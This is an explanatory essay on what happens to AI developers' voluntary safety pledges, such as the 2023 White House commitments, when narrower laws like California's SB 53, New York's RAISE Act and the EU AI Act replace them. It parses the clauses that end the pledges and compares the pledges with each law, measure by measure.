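# What happens to safety practices when voluntary pledges are replaced by narrower law

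## Voluntary pledges, the laws that follow them, and the gap between the two

In July 2023, seven AI developers voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their most powerful new models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The companies said in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that they intended to keep this promise "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

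A *voluntary pledge* is a public promise by a firm or an industry to do something that no law requires. If a later law on the same subject covers less than the pledge did, the measures it leaves out will continue only if the firm wants to keep them or something else obliges it to.

### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House pledge has eight parts. In plain words, each company undertook to:

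1. Have its own staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, an exercise known as red-teaming. The dangers include help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with hacking, control of physical equipment, self-copying, and bias.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments, through a common forum.
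3. Guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) by limiting staff access and watching for insiders who might leak them.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them, and offer a tool for checking whether a given item came from the company's system.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, the safety tests and their results, and its effects on matters such as fairness.
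7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change, and support the training of students and workers.

Some of these commitments, such as running a bounty programme, are much easier to check than others, such as giving enough priority to research. To score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight commitments into 30 narrower tests of their own. The companies averaged 53% on these tests. The researchers also found that the White House had set up no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did.

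Companies signed in three rounds. The fact sheet of 21 July 2023, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

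Where the July commitments refer to particular models, they cover only generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. That excluded every model then on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concludes that these commitments applied only to the next generation.

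The September signatories agreed to a different wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers models more advanced than any the signing company has itself produced. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have released a model far stronger than its last one without testing it, as long as the new model stayed short of the industry's best. The September wording covers that release, but it is softer in places. Companies need to address the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with their contracts and with privacy law. The White House announced Apple's signature without specifying which of the two versions Apple had accepted.

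The fact sheets are a poor guide to either version. For instance, they describe a promise to tell users when content is AI-generated, but the promise in the full text covers only sound and pictures. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that AI-written text had been left out. They also found that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let the public download one. A later law that omits these matters is no narrower than the pledge in those respects, because the pledge never covered them.

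### The terms, with an invented example

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, pledges five measures "until a law on AI safety takes effect". Two years later, such a law takes effect. It requires two of the five measures and is tougher on those two than Larkfield's pledge was, with fines and a government inspector.

| Larkfield's measure | Does the law require it? | What Larkfield does a year later |
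|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test each model before release | No | Stops |
| Few staff can reach the model weights | Yes, with fines | Continues, under inspection |
| Rewards for people who report flaws | No | Continues |
| Labels on AI-made images | No | Stops |
| A safety report with each model | Yes, with fines | Continues, in more detail |

Larkfield's pledge ends with a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a pledge or law on a set date or when a specified event occurs. When that event is the arrival of a law on the same subject, as it is here and in the White House text, the provision is called a *handover clause*. The event that ends the pledge is the *trigger*. Larkfield's trigger is the day the law takes effect, but real triggers are seldom so clear, and whether a pledge has ended can depend heavily on the meaning of a phrase such as "substantially the same issues".

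A *narrower law* covers fewer firms, products, risks or measures than the pledge it follows. Larkfield's law is narrower, but its fines make it stricter on what it does cover. Debates about new laws often conflate scope and strictness, with one side pointing to the fines and the other to the missing measures, and both can be right. The *scope gap* is the set of measures that the pledge contained but the law does not require. In Larkfield, these are outside testing, rewards and labels.

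*Release* is the end of the firm's duty under its pledge, and *rollback* is an actual reduction of a safety practice. Larkfield is released from all five measures on a single day. Any rollback can come months later, affect some measures but not others, and be partial. For example, a company may still invite outside testers but give them two days with a model instead of three weeks, as it did before.

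### Has the duty ended, has the practice ended, is the public less safe?

Replacing a voluntary pledge with a narrower law raises three separate questions, each needing different evidence. The wording of the pledge and the law determines whether a firm's duty to follow a safety practice has ended. Only evidence of the firm's conduct can show whether the practice itself has ended. Judging whether the public is less safe requires knowing what the practice was achieving.

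The effects of ending Larkfield's duties differ by practice. Larkfield no longer has to reward people for reporting flaws, but it still does because the reports are cheap and useful, so nobody is worse off. It no longer has to label its images and has stopped doing so, but the public has lost very little if picture-sharing sites had already begun to detect and label those images themselves. Outside testing is the worrying case, because the end of the duty led Larkfield to drop the practice. If outside experts had been catching dangerous faults that Larkfield's own staff missed, dropping the testing caused harm or at least made harm more likely.

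A company can also drop a practice while the duty is still in force. Larkfield might have broken its pledge by quietly dropping its outside testers a year before the law arrived. An observer who looked only at the switch from pledge to law would then blame the law for a loss that had already happened. The low average that Wang and colleagues reported is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although they scored companies on public evidence alone, and a company may do things it does not publish. A fair comparison is therefore between the law and what the company actually did under its pledge. A measure that existed only on paper still counts as part of the scope gap, but the public loses no actual protection when the company is released from it.

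The law may also add safety. Larkfield's law binds rivals that never pledged anything, and an inspector now checks claims that Larkfield used to make without outside verification. The public could be safer overall but more exposed to one particular danger. An assessment of the law's effect should consider each danger separately for as long as possible, because a more detailed safety report does not replace the tester who would have found the fault.

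Anthropic, for example, keeps its legal duties and its own promises in separate documents. On a page updated in July 2026, it describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as how it complies with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and with other regulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary, and the company intends it to reflect best practice even where that goes beyond the law. This separation makes the legal duties easy to identify, but it doesn't settle what happens to practices that appear only in the voluntary document, which Anthropic last revised in February 2026.

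### Why governments ask for pledges and firms give them

Governments ask for voluntary pledges mainly because laws are slow to pass. In July 2023 American legislators were still gathering information and were nowhere near a national AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the White House could do little else with a split Congress and wanted to be seen doing something. The administration was more hopeful, calling the pledge "only a first step" towards binding obligations. There is also an economic case for voluntary agreements. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, argued that agreements between regulators and polluters can cost less than regulation because firms have more freedom in how they meet the goal and the state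 has less to administer.

Firms have two conflicting motives for making voluntary pledges. One is to shape the coming law. Anna Makanju, then in charge of global affairs at OpenAI, presented the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new legislation. The other is to prevent a law, or at least a demanding one. Axios (2023) described voluntary commitments as an established tactic of technology companies for preventing legislation they dislike, but added that most AI companies had by then accepted some regulation as inevitable.

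In Segerson and Miceli's model of the preventive motive, firms generally agree to do more voluntarily when a law is more likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, looked for the same effect in data on seventeen toxic chemicals whose release American law did not then restrict. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and they were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used as a measure of the likelihood of regulation. This evidence is indirect. Companies had also just begun to disclose their releases under a federal requirement, so embarrassment may explain part of the fall.

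Maxwell and colleagues drew a reassuring conclusion from their theory, and it bears directly on handovers. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to lobby for a law, and the total cut is the sum of the two:

total cut = voluntary cut + cut required by law

Voluntary effort weakens the law that follows, but under the main conditions studied, it does so by less than one unit for each unit of effort. In an invented example, lobbying without any voluntary effort produces a law that requires a cut of 4 units. If firms first cut 3 units on their own, the law requires only 2 more, so the public gains from a larger total cut of 5.

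That result depends on Maxwell and colleagues' stated assumption that the voluntary cut is binding, as when a firm has built cleaner technology into its plant and cannot easily remove it. A handover clause releases the firm from its voluntary cut when the law arrives. If the firm then drops the whole cut of 3, only the law's 2 remains, which is half of what the public would have had without any pledge. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a safety measure is more like installed machinery or a yearly expense. A secure computing facility for model weights is closer to machinery, while a contract with outside testers is an expense that the firm can let lapse.

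*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found in experiments that even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. If AI is similar, a pledge can help produce the narrower law that later replaces it. The first reactions in Washington did not fit that pattern. Within days of the White House announcement, Axios quoted Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal insisting that Congress still had to legislate. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) identifies a separate drawback in a formal model, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but delays action.

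Companies have continued to make voluntary pledges. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment meant that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted that calls for tighter guardrails were growing at the time, which is when the economic models would predict such a pledge.

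### Where to begin when judging a handover

Finding the scope gap starts with the full text of the right version of the pledge, including what the firm promised, for which products, and what exactly ends the promise. The pledge can then be compared with the law, measure by measure. If there is no gap, there is little left to worry about, whatever happens to the pledge.

If a pledge covers measures that the law does not, the next step is to establish who decides that the trigger for ending the pledge has occurred. The White House text names no one, so in practice each company judges for itself. The step after that is to check whether anything else still obliges the firm to continue, such as a contract, another pledge or the law on deceptive business practices. Doing this before forecasting the firm's behaviour shortens the list of measures that need a forecast. Whether the firm is likely to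 continue the remaining measures depends on the burden and benefit of each. The effect on safety comes last because it depends on all the earlier answers, and it should be judged against what the firm was actually doing.

Someone still negotiating the terms can take the same steps in reverse. They would start with the practices whose loss would do the most harm, then write the trigger so that a law omitting those practices does not end the duty to keep them.

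## Reading the clause that ends a pledge

In the opening paragraph of the 2023 White House pledge, the companies say they "intend" their promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House used the same words in July and September 2023 and did not define any of them. The July fact sheet, as AGORA preserves it, omits this sentence, so anyone who read only the fact sheet would have thought the pledge was open-ended.

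Nearly every word in the clause allows an interpretation that ends the pledge early and another that keeps it going.

| Words | Ends the pledge sooner | Keeps it alive longer |
|---|---|---|
| "intend" | A plan, which a company may change at any time | A promise to continue at least until the trigger |
| "remain in effect" | A commitment is over once the company has performed it, or once the administration that took it has gone | A commitment applies again to each new model |
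| "regulations" | Any binding rule, including state and foreign law | Federal rules only |
| "substantially the same" | A broad overlap | A close match |
| "issues" | Subjects, such as cybersecurity | Measures, such as testing by outside experts |
| "come into force" | The day of signing | The day an authority can punish a breach |

### "Intend" and "remain in effect"

The companies "commit" to do things throughout the eight commitments, but the drafters chose the weaker word "intend" for how long the pledge would last. A company that wanted to leave before any law was in place could cite that difference. But if companies could withdraw whenever they liked, there was little point in describing an event that would end the pledge. The companies also made the pledge publicly, which weakens the case for leaving early. According to *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*,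 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would look at the overall message an ordinary consumer took from the pledge, whatever wiggle room a contracts lawyer might find. Few consumers who heard the July announcement would have thought that the companies could abandon all their commitments a month later.

A company can intend to continue a practice until a law arrives without intending to stop on that day. The clause does not require it to drop the practice then, or to announce that it considers itself released.

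The phrase "remain in effect" leaves open whether a company can finish a commitment. Some commitments look like single acts. A company that promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety standards could argue that it had fulfilled the commitment on the day it joined. That argument fails for red-teaming and public reports, which the companies promised for new models as they came out.

The text gives little support for another argument a company might make, that its pledge was to President Biden's administration and ended when he left office. The drafters tied the end of the pledge to regulation and could easily have tied it to a presidential term instead.

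A pledge can also be in effect but apply to almost nothing. The July version covers only models beyond the "current industry frontier", so its scope depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every leading model since then. If it means the day a model is released, the pledge covers only a model that beats all its rivals on that day. The models listed as examples favour the first reading, but the White House introduced them with "e.g.", so the second is still possible.

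### "Regulations"

In American legal usage, a statute is a law that Congress passes, whereas a regulation is usually a rule that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. The pledge's drafters may have had this distinction in mind, because they described the commitments as consistent with existing "laws and regulations" in the sentence just before the end clause, but wrote only "regulations" in the end clause. On a strict reading, an Act of Congress would not end the pledge until an agency had issued rules under it.

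A federal statute very probably counts as "regulation" under the pledge. Limiting the word to agency rules is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. According to the cover page, the administration will pursue bipartisan legislation. If Congress had passed a detailed AI safety act that needed no agency rules, it would be odd to hold that the pledge continued because no such rules existed. The pledge is also addressed to the public, so its words should have their everyday meaning, and in everyday speech "AI regulation" includes statutes.

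It is less clear whether a state law would satisfy the clause. California's SB 53 binds several of the signatories, and one of them could reasonably argue that it now faces regulation on the subject, since the clause does not specify federal regulation. But the companies made their pledge to the federal government, and the steps for the United States that the White House listed on the cover page were federal. A state law that applies only to developers above a certain size can also leave some signatories uncovered.

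The companies' behaviour suggests that foreign law does not end the pledge. Morrison Foerster's July 2023 note mentioned that China had recently released rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. If any country's regulations could end the pledge, those rules might have ended it within a month. Yet eight more companies signed the same clause that September, which would have made no sense if it had already been triggered.

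The same reasoning applies to executive orders, which a president issues without Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Apple joined the pledge nine months later, so neither Apple nor the White House can have thought the order had already ended the pledge. This is evidence of how the parties understood the clause, and probably better evidence than dictionary definitions.

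### "Substantially the same issues"

A company that wants the pledge to end early will stress the word "issues", while a critic who wants it to last longer will stress "substantially the same", and both readings have some merit.

The drafters could have been more exact than "issues" by writing "regulations requiring substantially the same measures" or "the same commitments". An issue is normally a subject that people need to deal with, such as the theft of model weights, and two rules can deal with it in quite different ways. Suppose a law requires each developer to test whether its own models could help with biological weapons, but gives outsiders no role. If issues are subjects, the law covers the issue and counts towards ending the promise to use outside experts. If issues are measures, outside testing is a separate issue that the law does not cover.

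"Substantially the same" works in the other direction, because it allows small differences but not large ones. A&O Shearman's *Biden administration secures commitment leading AI developers* summarised the clause for clients as regulations covering "similar issues", which is a much lower bar. A law on deepfakes in election advertising deals with an issue similar to the pledge's commitment on marking AI-made images, but hardly anyone would call the two substantially the same.

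On the reading that gives both phrases a meaning, a law ends the pledge only if it deals with nearly all the pledge's subjects, though it need not use the same means. The clause would then protect the pledge much better against narrow laws than against weak ones. A law confined to catastrophic risks would leave the pledge standing, because the pledge also deals with bias, privacy and AI-made media. But a law that touched every subject could end the pledge even if it required little more than a paragraph on each in an annual report.

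### "Come into force"

The law firms that summarised the clause in 2023 changed these words too. Morrison Foerster wrote that the pledge would last until regulations were "enacted", Davis Wright Tremaine wrote "implemented", and A&O Shearman wrote "in place". The choice of word can move the end of the pledge by years.

A law can enter into force well before its duties apply. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August that year, with duties for developers of general-purpose models applying a year later and the European Commission's power to fine those developers starting a year after that. If a pledge ended when the Act "came into force", in the technical EU sense, it would have ended a year before those developers had any duties under the Act.

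American bills can produce a similar gap. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Representative Trahan, describes a bill that would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These are the published documents in which AI developers explain how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. If such a bill became law and companies treated the signing as the trigger, they could drop their pledges before anyone had written the requirements meant to replace them.

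The most sensible date for the pledge to end is the one on which companies must start to do what the law requires. That date also fits the purpose of a temporary pledge, since it leaves no period in which neither the pledge nor the law applies. The date of signing is the weakest candidate, because lawyers use "come into force" to distinguish a law that has legal effect from one that a legislature has only passed. Waiting for enforcement would be too late, because a law binds people before anyone breaks it, and if every company complied there might never be a fine.

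### Whether the pledge ends all at once

Suppose that a federal law takes effect which deals fully with three of the eight commitments and ignores the other five. There are three possible outcomes:

- All eight commitments end, because the law covers the subjects that matter most.
- The three matching commitments end, and the other five continue.
- Nothing ends, because a law that ignores five commitments out of eight does not cover substantially the same issues.

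The grammar suggests that the commitments all end together, because the clause sets one condition for "these voluntary commitments" as a group and doesn't use a word such as "each" or "respectively". If they can only end together, a law that covers only three of the eight is hard to call "substantially the same", so on a literal reading none of them ends.

Ending the pledge item by item fits its purpose better. Governments and companies agree on temporary pledges to fill a gap until the law does, so it seems natural for the pledge to shrink as the law grows. Whether the pledge ends item by item or continues in full makes little practical difference, because the law already requires the three matching practices and the other five continue either way. Only the reading on which everything ends would release a company from practices that no law requires, and it has the least support in the text.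 A company that relied on it would need to explain why a law on three subjects covers substantially the same issues as a pledge on eight.

### If the law is repealed, struck down or delayed

The clause does not cover what happens if the law is later repealed. "Until" normally marks an end, and something that has ended does not restart by itself. American law treats statutes the same way. When Congress repeals an act that had repealed an older one, the older act stays repealed unless Congress expressly revives it. By analogy, a company released from its pledge by a law in 2027 would not be bound again if Congress repealed that law in 2029.

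The argument that repealing the law revives a pledge relies on the pledge's purpose. If the companies meant their pledges to cover a period without regulation, a repeal creates another such period. That may be a good reason to ask a company to renew its pledge, but it is a weak basis for claiming that the company never stopped being bound.

When a court strikes down a law as unconstitutional, it often treats the law as invalid from the start, so it is fair to argue that the law never triggered the end of the pledge. If a judge only suspends the law while a case continues, the pledge arguably continues too, at least if the suspension comes before companies had to comply. A delay by the legislature matters most if the pledge is read as ending on the day the law is signed, because the delay then lengthens the period in which neither the pledge nor the law applies.

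President Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting safety tests in January 2025. If the order had already ended the pledge on those matters, its revocation would have left neither an order nor a pledge requiring companies to share what they knew about dangerous capabilities. On the better reading, the order never triggered the clause that ends the pledge, so revoking it did not change the pledge.

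### How other pledges deal with later law

In September 2023, Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, with measures for firms to apply ahead of binding rules under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The stronger reading is that the code still applies, because firms agreed to act before regulation arrived and it has not arrived. A signatory could still argue that the code lapsed with the bill. Because the code refers only to AIDA, it is also unclear whether a different Canadian AI law would end the commitments.

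Meanwhile, the code is serving a purpose it was never meant for. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a committee of Canada's House of Commons, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that voluntary codes are useful for getting started quickly. He also called the code very vague and warned that relying on it favours companies that avoid the expense by not signing. Those faults are tolerable in a code that lasts two years but much less so in one that may last indefinitely.

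The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain no clause that ends them when a law takes over. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments. If a law ended the White House pledge, a company that had signed both would therefore still have much the same promises to keep under the Seoul text. The main weakness of the Seoul text is that the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change in public, so a company can reduce a practice without waiting for any law. The official text is the better source for checking these terms, since AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy and carries a warning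 that footnotes may be missing.

The EU AI Pact reverses the usual order because the law came before the pledges. Companies that join it pledge to start applying parts of the AI Act before they are legally required to. Where a pledge copies a duty in the Act, the law covers everything the pledge did once the duty takes effect. But such a pledge adds little to the Act beyond an earlier start. If legislators later remove the duty, a company can say that it only promised to comply early.

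The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026 takes a more durable approach. In one page, it describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

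Two sentences in the accord deal with later legislation, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes both. The first is "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In the second, which begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", the signatories say they believe the controls and audits are critical to a safe future for everyone, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) has "laws and regulations" in the first sentence, but this difference does not affect when the pledge ends.

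Nothing in those sentences ends the commitments when a law passes. If Congress required outside audits but not the board committee, a signatory could not cite the new law as a reason to dissolve its committee, because "regardless" applies after a law passes as well as before. Duball called the pact a stopgap until federal legislation. That is a fair description of its political role but not of its terms, since a stopgap would end once the legislation passed.

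It is less certain what the companies must keep doing. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin found the word "will" only in the promise to meet regularly about standards. According to webindia123, the document "mandates" the four layers, but Singh (2026) wrote more accurately in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* that it "urged" them.

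Martin's criticism is right about most of the page, but the sentence on legislation is firmer than he allows. "Committed to doing this" is a promise to implement the controls and audits. But the four layers are so general that a company could cut its outside audit from months to days and still claim to have one. The 2023 pledge is more detailed and has an end clause that companies can argue about. The 2026 pledge has no such clause, and it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it.

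### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Anyone can look up these pledges and argue about their wording, but the public could not do this with the voluntary testing framework when the Trump administration completed it in August 2026. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework came out of an executive order issued at the start of June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which asks AI companies to show the government powerful new models before the public gets them. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, places the order a day before OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework.

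Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was unclassified, but the White House had not published it. The tests and the thresholds that decide which models it covers were classified.

If Congress later required previews of certain models, an outsider trying to judge whether the voluntary framework had ended would need to know whether it has an end clause and what the clause says. If the clause depended on the law covering the same models, the outsider would also need to know the thresholds, which would still be secret. A company could stop offering previews and describe this as the agreed ending, and nobody outside could show otherwise. The secrecy could also hurt an honest company, which could not prove to the public that the framework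 had ended if critics accused it of breaking its word.

### Questions to put to an end clause

1. Is this the full official text? Fact sheets, news reports and law firms' summaries can omit the clause or change its key words.
2. Do the companies promise to continue, or only state an intention?
3. Can anything other than a law end the pledge, such as a fixed date or a revision by the company?
4. Which kinds of law count? The answer should cover statutes, agency rules, executive orders, state laws and foreign laws.
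5. Does the clause refer to a subject or to a particular bill? If it names a bill, what happens if the bill dies?
6. Must the law deal with the same subjects, or require the same measures? How much may it leave out?
7. Which date matters: signing, the day companies must comply, or the day an authority can punish them?
8. If the law covers only some of the commitments, do the others continue?
9. What happens if the legislature delays or repeals the law, or a court suspends it?
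10. Must a company announce that it considers itself released, and who settles the matter if others disagree?
11. Can an outsider read everything needed to answer these questions, including the thresholds that decide which models the pledge covers?

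## Comparing a pledge with a new law, item by item

Comparing the 2023 pledge with a law measure by measure settles much of the disagreement about whether the law covers "substantially the same issues" and shows what is still disputed.

### Six points to compare

The first step is to split the pledge into measures, each a single action that a company could drop while keeping the others. For example, the White House commitment on model weights contains three measures: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Wang and colleagues have in effect done this for the whole pledge by taking each of their 30 tests word for word from its text.

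The second step is to compare each measure with the law on six points. The table below does this for testing by outside experts, using SB 53, the California law Governor Newsom signed in September 2025.

| Point | The 2023 pledge | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Sixteen signatories | Developers with a model above a computing threshold and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Which models | Major public releases that beat the industry's best model, or the company's own | General-purpose models above the threshold, including those a company uses extensively in-house |
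| Which risks | Weapons, hacking, control of equipment, self-copying, bias | Catastrophes only |
| What the firm must do | Draw on independent experts for each release | Describe how it uses outside assessors, and keep to that description |
| Whom it must tell | The public | The public, in summary |
| What happens on breach | The text sets no penalty | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The law partly covers the pledge's commitment to outside testing. It applies to more models than the pledge, which covers only public releases. But it does not cover all the risks that the pledge does, and it lets a company decide how much work to give outside testers.

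A measure is *covered* if the law requires it with only small differences. It is *partly covered* if the law requires a weaker version, limits it to some of the risks, requires fewer people to be informed, or requires the company to have a policy on the matter but leaves the policy's content open. It is *absent* if the law requires nothing similar. The sixth point does not affect the mark, because a fine makes a law stricter but does not add a measure that the law leaves out.

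No law applies to exactly the sixteen companies that signed the pledge, so the comparison also depends on the company. The counts below assume the kind of signatory that the laws cover most fully, one with revenue above $500 million whose newest model exceeds every computing threshold and is on sale in California, New York and the EU. Most of the duties would not apply to a smaller signatory. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models.

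### What the three laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Those with revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights.

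With each new model, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

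- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

The law's second item seems not to cover attacks that a criminal directs and the model only assists, whereas the pledge covers any way a model can help with hacking.

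Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and a heavily amended version replaced it when she signed that on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely follows California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten subjects as California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The bill covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

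The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each company must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

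The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this category. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter asks developers to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone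 qualified. Developers send the resulting reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### The result for the eight commitments

| Commitment | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU model duties with the Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partly | Partly | Partly | Routine tests for bias; outside experts at every major release |
| 2. Sharing information | Partly | Partly | Partly | A forum with other companies |
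| 3. Protecting weights | Partly | Partly | Covered | In the state laws, any specific safeguard |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | Absent | Absent | Partly | Rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour |
| 5. Marking AI-made media | Absent | Absent | Absent | Everything |
| 6. Public reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | In the state laws, limitations and fairness; in the EU, routine publication |
| 7. Research on harms to society | Absent | Absent | Absent | Everything |
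| 8. AI for large problems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Everything |
| **Covered / partly / absent** | **0 / 4 / 4** | **0 / 4 / 4** | **1 / 4 / 3** | |

Several of these marks are debatable. Both state laws require a company to have and follow practices for securing model weights against outsiders and insiders, but they don't say what the practices must be. The European Code is much more detailed, and includes limits on access and precautions against staff who might leak a model. It also provides for bug bounties, but only for security flaws, while the pledge also includes rewards for finding unsafe behaviour.

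The seventh commitment is marked "absent" because it is mainly about research on bias, privacy and children's safety, which SB 53 does not cover. A "partly" could be justified, since the commitment also includes "empowering trust and safety teams" and the law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and want to report concerns.

The EU scores better only because of the Code. The Act alone does not require outside testers or bounties, and it requires only an "adequate" level of security. Without the Code, the European column would read 0 / 4 / 4, the same as the other two. A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

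The low scores partly reflect the two American legislatures' aim of turning an existing industry practice into law. Both wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The practice comes more from the 2024 Seoul commitments than from the White House pledge, so the laws would match the Seoul text much more closely.

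### Counting subjects, then counting measures

If "issues" in the pledge's end clause means broad subjects, a law scores a point for each commitment whose topic it addresses in any way. SB 53 then scores five out of eight. It addresses testing, information sharing, security and public reporting. It also marginally addresses flaws that outsiders discover, because it lets members of the public report serious incidents to the state. The RAISE Act and the EU duties for general-purpose models also score five, for the same reasons.

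If "issues" means measures, each of the 30 items that Wang and colleagues took from the pledge needs its own mark. Each cell below gives the number of measures covered, partly covered and absent. The results are the same for the two state laws.

| Commitment | Measures | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU model duties with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 0 |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
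| 3. Protecting weights | 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
| 5. Marking AI-made media | 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 2 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| 7. Research on harms to society | 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| 8. AI for large problems | 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **3 / 8 / 19** | **4 / 13 / 13** |

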